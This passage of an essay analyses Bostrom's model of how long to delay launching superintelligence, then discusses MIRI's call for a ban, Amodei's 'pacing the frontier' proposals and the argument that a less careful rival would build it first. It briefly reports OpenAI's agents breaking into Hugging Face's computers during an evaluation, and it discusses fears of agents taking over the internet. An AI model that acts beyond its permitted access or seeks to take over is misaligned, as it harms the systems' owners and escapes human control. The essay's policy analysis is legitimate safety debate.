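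His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average living person has about 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If a launch has a chance x of killing everybody, the expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. If superintelligence extended remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

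The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If the figure were a million years, the same rule would permit a 99.996% chance of killing everyone, and few people would accept that bet for themselves, let alone for others. The limit is lower for anyone who cares less about the distant future. If a person values each year 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's formulas make the 40 years worth about 18 and the 1,400 years worth about 33, which lowers the limit to about 44%.

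### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows launch to be delayed, as a patient might postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. The model assumes that a person's chance of dying each year (the hazard rate) is 2.5% before launch and about 0.07% after a successful one. The risk of an AI catastrophe falls from its starting level by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances.

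In a simplified calculation of the trade-off, yearly mortality is 2.5%, and the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. The last column gives the chance that someone alive today survives both the wait and the launch.

| Years of waiting | AI risk at launch | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 88% | 62% |
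| 9 | 19% | 80% | 64% |
| 15 | 10% | 68% | 61% |
| 30 | 2% | 47% | 46% |

The first year of waiting removes five percentage points of AI risk, which easily outweighs a 2.5% chance of dying. After nine years, another year of research would remove only about two points, slightly too little to make up for that year's deaths. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for about nine years, until the AI risk has fallen to about 19%.

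The full model, which counts years of life instead of just survival, gives a best delay of 9.4 years. Its formula for the delay is t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], where p₀ is the starting AI risk, m₀ and m₁ are the hazard rates before and after launch, and r is the rate at which the AI risk decays. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. The next table gives some of Bostrom's results, with one correction. For a 95% risk that falls 1% a year, the published delay is 14.3 years, but a reader in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noticed that it should be about 31.4.

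| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

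In the model, the longest waits come from a high starting risk and fairly slow research progress. If research is very fast, it soon removes most of the risk, so the wait is short. If research makes no progress, people die during the wait and the launch is no safer, so it is best to launch at once unless the risk is above 97%, in which case it is best never to launch.

Bostrom also varies the values in the model. For a 50% risk that falls 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years when people discount the future by 3% a year. It drops to 6.7 years if life after launch is also twice as good, then rises to 8.4 if people are moderately averse to gambling with their lives. These delays are fairly similar, but when the risk falls only 1% a year, the same changes move the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years, back to launching at once, and then to waiting 4.4 years.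 Two people with the same beliefs about AI could therefore disagree sharply about when to launch because they value the future differently.

Even the cautious version, with the 8.4-year delay, launches when there is still about a 21% chance that everyone dies.

### A pause just before deployment

Bostrom suspects that waiting a year reduces risk more late in development than early on. Before AGI exists, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which findings will apply to AGI. Once it exists, they can study the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months after AGI becomes possible, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

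If the risk is 20% when that period begins, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, by which time the risk has roughly halved. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan also involves reaching AGI sooner than people otherwise would.

A late pause comes out best in the model because Bostrom assumes that safety research is fastest at that point. This is plausible because engineers usually learn more from a working machine than from a design. But a pause before deployment protects people only if the developer can safely keep the finished system in the laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during an evaluation, before any release, so such a pause might begin after the danger has started.

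He also models safety tests for a decision-maker who doesn't know the system's starting risk. A system with risk r fails each test with probability r. The best launch date then depends on the results, coming sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Such tests are good at identifying very dangerous systems but poor at detecting smaller differences in risk. If a system is equally likely to carry a 10% or a 20% risk, one pass raises the probability that its risk is 10% from 50% to only 53%.

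### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could make things worse. It could come too early, so that people think it pointless and refuse another pause when one is needed. It could drive development into secret projects or less cooperative countries, or exempt the armed forces and shift the work towards weapons. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly once the pause ends. A pause meant to be temporary could also become permanent.

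The benefits and risks of a pause depend largely on who imposes it. A leading company can use its lead to take extra precautions. This kind of pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but Bostrom thinks current leads are only a few months. Governments can make a pause last longer and apply to everyone, but with a greater risk of bad rules and of a ban that remains in force after it is no longer needed. An international agreement could stop firms from moving abroad to avoid a pause, provided inspectors can check compliance. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI computing centres are idle.

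Some forum readers found the list one-sided. One pointed out that several items describe a pause that fails to stop development, which is an argument for designing the pause better. The same reader noted that governments already control nuclear material without global totalitarianism, and thought large data centres were currently no harder to control. That may be true, but controlling them will get harder if developers need less computing power to reach dangerous capabilities.

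### Objections to the timing model

The most common objection to Bostrom's model is that it gives no weight to future generations. If everyone dies, the loss includes all the people who might have lived later. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the omission especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously.

Even a little concern for later generations changes the answer. A reader rebuilt the model to see what would happen if living people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for their sake. With an AI risk that starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, the best delay went from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would still be about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

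A planner who cares only about humanity's survival would wait longer, because everyday deaths would no longer be a reason to hurry. The only reason to hurry would be the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that chance were 0.1%, the best wait under the simplified calculation would be 38 years instead of nine, by which time the AI risk would have fallen below 1%. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* makes the same comparison and concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk only if AI is dangerous relative to the other threats. The 0.1% is an invented figure, and the chance might be higher in a world with more engineered pathogens, which would leave less time to wait.

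Another reader tested the model with a different deal, in which superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and the other 3% would live for 1,400 years. Most people would be appalled by this deal, yet the simple model treats it as equivalent to a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies. Anyone who cares about the future should think the gamble even worse, because the deal guarantees some survivors. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He added that people may reasonably object to the deal because its outcomes are so unequal. His answer is fair, but it implies that life expectancy alone is a poor basis for the decision.

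Unequal outcomes could arise without any such deal. If only one person in ten received the longer life, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the simple rule would still permit a risk of up to 77%, even though the other nine would face that risk with no benefit. Other readers complained that the model treats death as the worst possible result, although an AI that obeyed a few powerful people could let them do worse things to everyone else.

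Häggström also objects that the public hasn't consented to the risk. He thinks most people would be baffled by the question if offered a life of 1,000 years in return for accepting even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. He wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He may be wrong about public opinion. In the forum discussion, one reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. But the surgery comparison assumes a patient who has agreed to the operation, and a company that launches superintelligence would be risking the lives of eight billion people who haven't agreed to it.

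Several readers also suggested alternatives to superintelligence for saving people who would otherwise die, such as less general AI, longevity research or brain preservation. Bostrom partly agrees. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, because most people alive now could then expect to live to see it. He doubts that near-AGI systems would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials, and thinks these systems might well raise death rates by making weapons easier to build.

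The inputs are also unknown. Estimates of the starting risk range far above and below Irving's 50%, and nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces it. In the main table, the best choice at a 50% starting risk is to launch at once if the risk falls 1% a year, and to wait over nine years if it falls 10% a year. Existing evidence can't reliably distinguish those rates. Bostrom told readers not to focus too much on the exact numbers, and wrote in his paper that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

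Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility, and the prospect of policymakers getting hold of the paper gives him nightmares. Responding to similar criticism on the forum, Bostrom said that the person-affecting standard is not the one he would endorse all things considered, and that philosophers often work out what a single standard implies before combining it with others. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but he writes in the abstract, without qualification, that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette", so readers who take the paper as a recommendation are not simply careless.

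### The case for prohibition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants the world to stop developing more powerful AI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that there is no reason for AI to level off at human ability, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that these would very probably be the wrong ones, and that people could not survive a contest with it. If superintelligence is built with anything like today's methods, MIRI writes, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

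The claim about ability has good evidence. Within a year, AI went from never having won a Go match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. The claim about goals is more controversial. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about those systems turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that if Amodei has learned something in the laboratory that makes catastrophe unlikely, he ought to explain what it is.

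Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better methods. According to Bostrom, they want people to build superintelligence after a very long delay, and suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to help do it safely. Their ban is therefore also a way of waiting for readiness, and it depends on genetic engineering that could take a generation or never work.

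A person can support a ban without being as pessimistic as MIRI. Someone who expects a 20% risk and cares about future generations has good reason to wait many years if research would reduce the risk, and a ban may be the only way to secure that much time. The main difficulty is keeping it in force in every country for that long without creating an authority that is itself dangerous.

### The case for pacing

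Pacing means slowing development without stopping it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to coverage listed by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The request is modest in that a government could build the tools and never use them. But without a way to verify that others have slowed down, each company would have to take its competitors' word for it.

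In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those early models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles Bostrom's argument for pausing late, though Amodei wants to slow down before AGI rather than after it.

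In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

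The difference between 14 and 90 days matters more as research gets faster. If each generation of models takes four months to produce the next, a 14-day wait barely slows progress. If AI cut that time to one month, a 75-day wait would keep the time between generations at about three and a half months, while a 14-day wait would let it fall to six weeks. These cycle times are invented, and the real effect would be smaller if companies kept using older models during the wait.

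A 90-day wait would do relatively little harm even by Bostrom's person-affecting standard. About 15 million people die in that time, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.2 percentage points. It is hard to show, though, that waiting 90 days would reduce the risk at all.

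Some critics don't trust the person making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay, so investors evidently did not expect the plan to hurt the company much. The proposal could still be right even if it serves its author, and the proposed laws would bind Anthropic too. But Karpf's complaint is a good reason for someone else to write the details.

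Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is frustrated that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Whether this is true affects how long to wait. Testing for 90 days could be very useful if the remaining problems mostly need careful work, but it could leave the same questions unanswered if nobody yet knows how to solve them.

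Some New York legislators want AI companies to start coordinating their pace of development without waiting for Congress. Senator Gounardes' *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* asks them to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties can verify. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

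### If a less careful rival would get there first

AI companies often answer calls to stop by arguing that someone worse would build the technology instead. Anthropic, quoted by Lawfare, argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei rejects a pause with a similar argument about countries, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

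Suppose a careful company's superintelligence would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's would carry a 40% risk. If the careful company drops out, the risk is 40%. If it competes and has a 60% chance of finishing first, the risk is 28%, so competing looks better. But competition may also make both companies rush. If rushing adds 10 percentage points to each company's risk, the total is 38%, only slightly lower than if the careful company drops out. If it adds 15 points, the total is 43%, and dropping out is safer.

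The argument therefore holds only under certain conditions:

- The rival would build the system soon anyway. If it depends on the leader's published methods, or on investment that the leader's success attracts, the leader is helping to create the danger it describes.
- The careful company really is more careful, and stays that way under pressure. Every company can believe this about itself, and they cannot all be right.
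- It uses its lead for safety. In the scenario where research goes fastest at the start, a company that spent a 3.6-month lead on a pause could cut a 20% risk to about 14%. A company that spends the lead on a stronger model gains nothing in safety.
- No agreement is available that would slow both sides. If one is, the company should compare competing with that agreement as well as with dropping out alone.

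Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic makes up for this by getting competitors to copy its safety practices. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This may well happen, but the evidence is his own account, and it doesn't show that the improvement in their practices outweighs the extra speed.

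The argument also has little force for many organisations that adopt AI rather than build it. A hospital considering an AI system for emergency triage loses some efficiency if a neighbouring hospital adopts it first, but it can learn from the neighbour's mistakes. A country facing AI-assisted attacks is in a different position, because refusing to adopt AI itself does not stop the attackers.

### What has to improve during the wait

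In the reversal test, people who think today is too early have to say what would be better later. The same question applies to any proposed delay. In Bostrom's table, waiting without safety progress achieves nothing at any risk below 97%. A delay that leaves hospitals, laboratories and laws unchanged also does little for a society's readiness.

A delay can help if it gives work already under way time to finish. If a country needs 18 months to build the laboratories that would detect a new pathogen, and expects the dangerous AI capability in 12 months, a six-month delay closes the gap and a 90-day delay halves it. But if the health ministry responds to a six-month delay by starting six months later, the country will be no readier when the capability arrives than it would have been without the delay.

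Different kinds of readiness also need different kinds of delay. Research on controlling AI may need access to the strongest models, so a ban on building them could slow that research too. Building vaccine factories and repairing software don't require a new model every few months, and almost any delay helps with them if somebody funds the work during it.

Whoever orders a wait should also say what would end it. The wait that a model calculates shrinks as research reduces the risk, which answers one forum reader's fear that a model showing a three-year wait today would show three more years every time somebody consulted it. Bostrom describes a more realistic way for a delay to become permanent. The people who control the launch may usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group of them could find it sensible to wait a little longer. Patients who are dying now would have more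 reason to ask what the researchers had finished since the last postponement.
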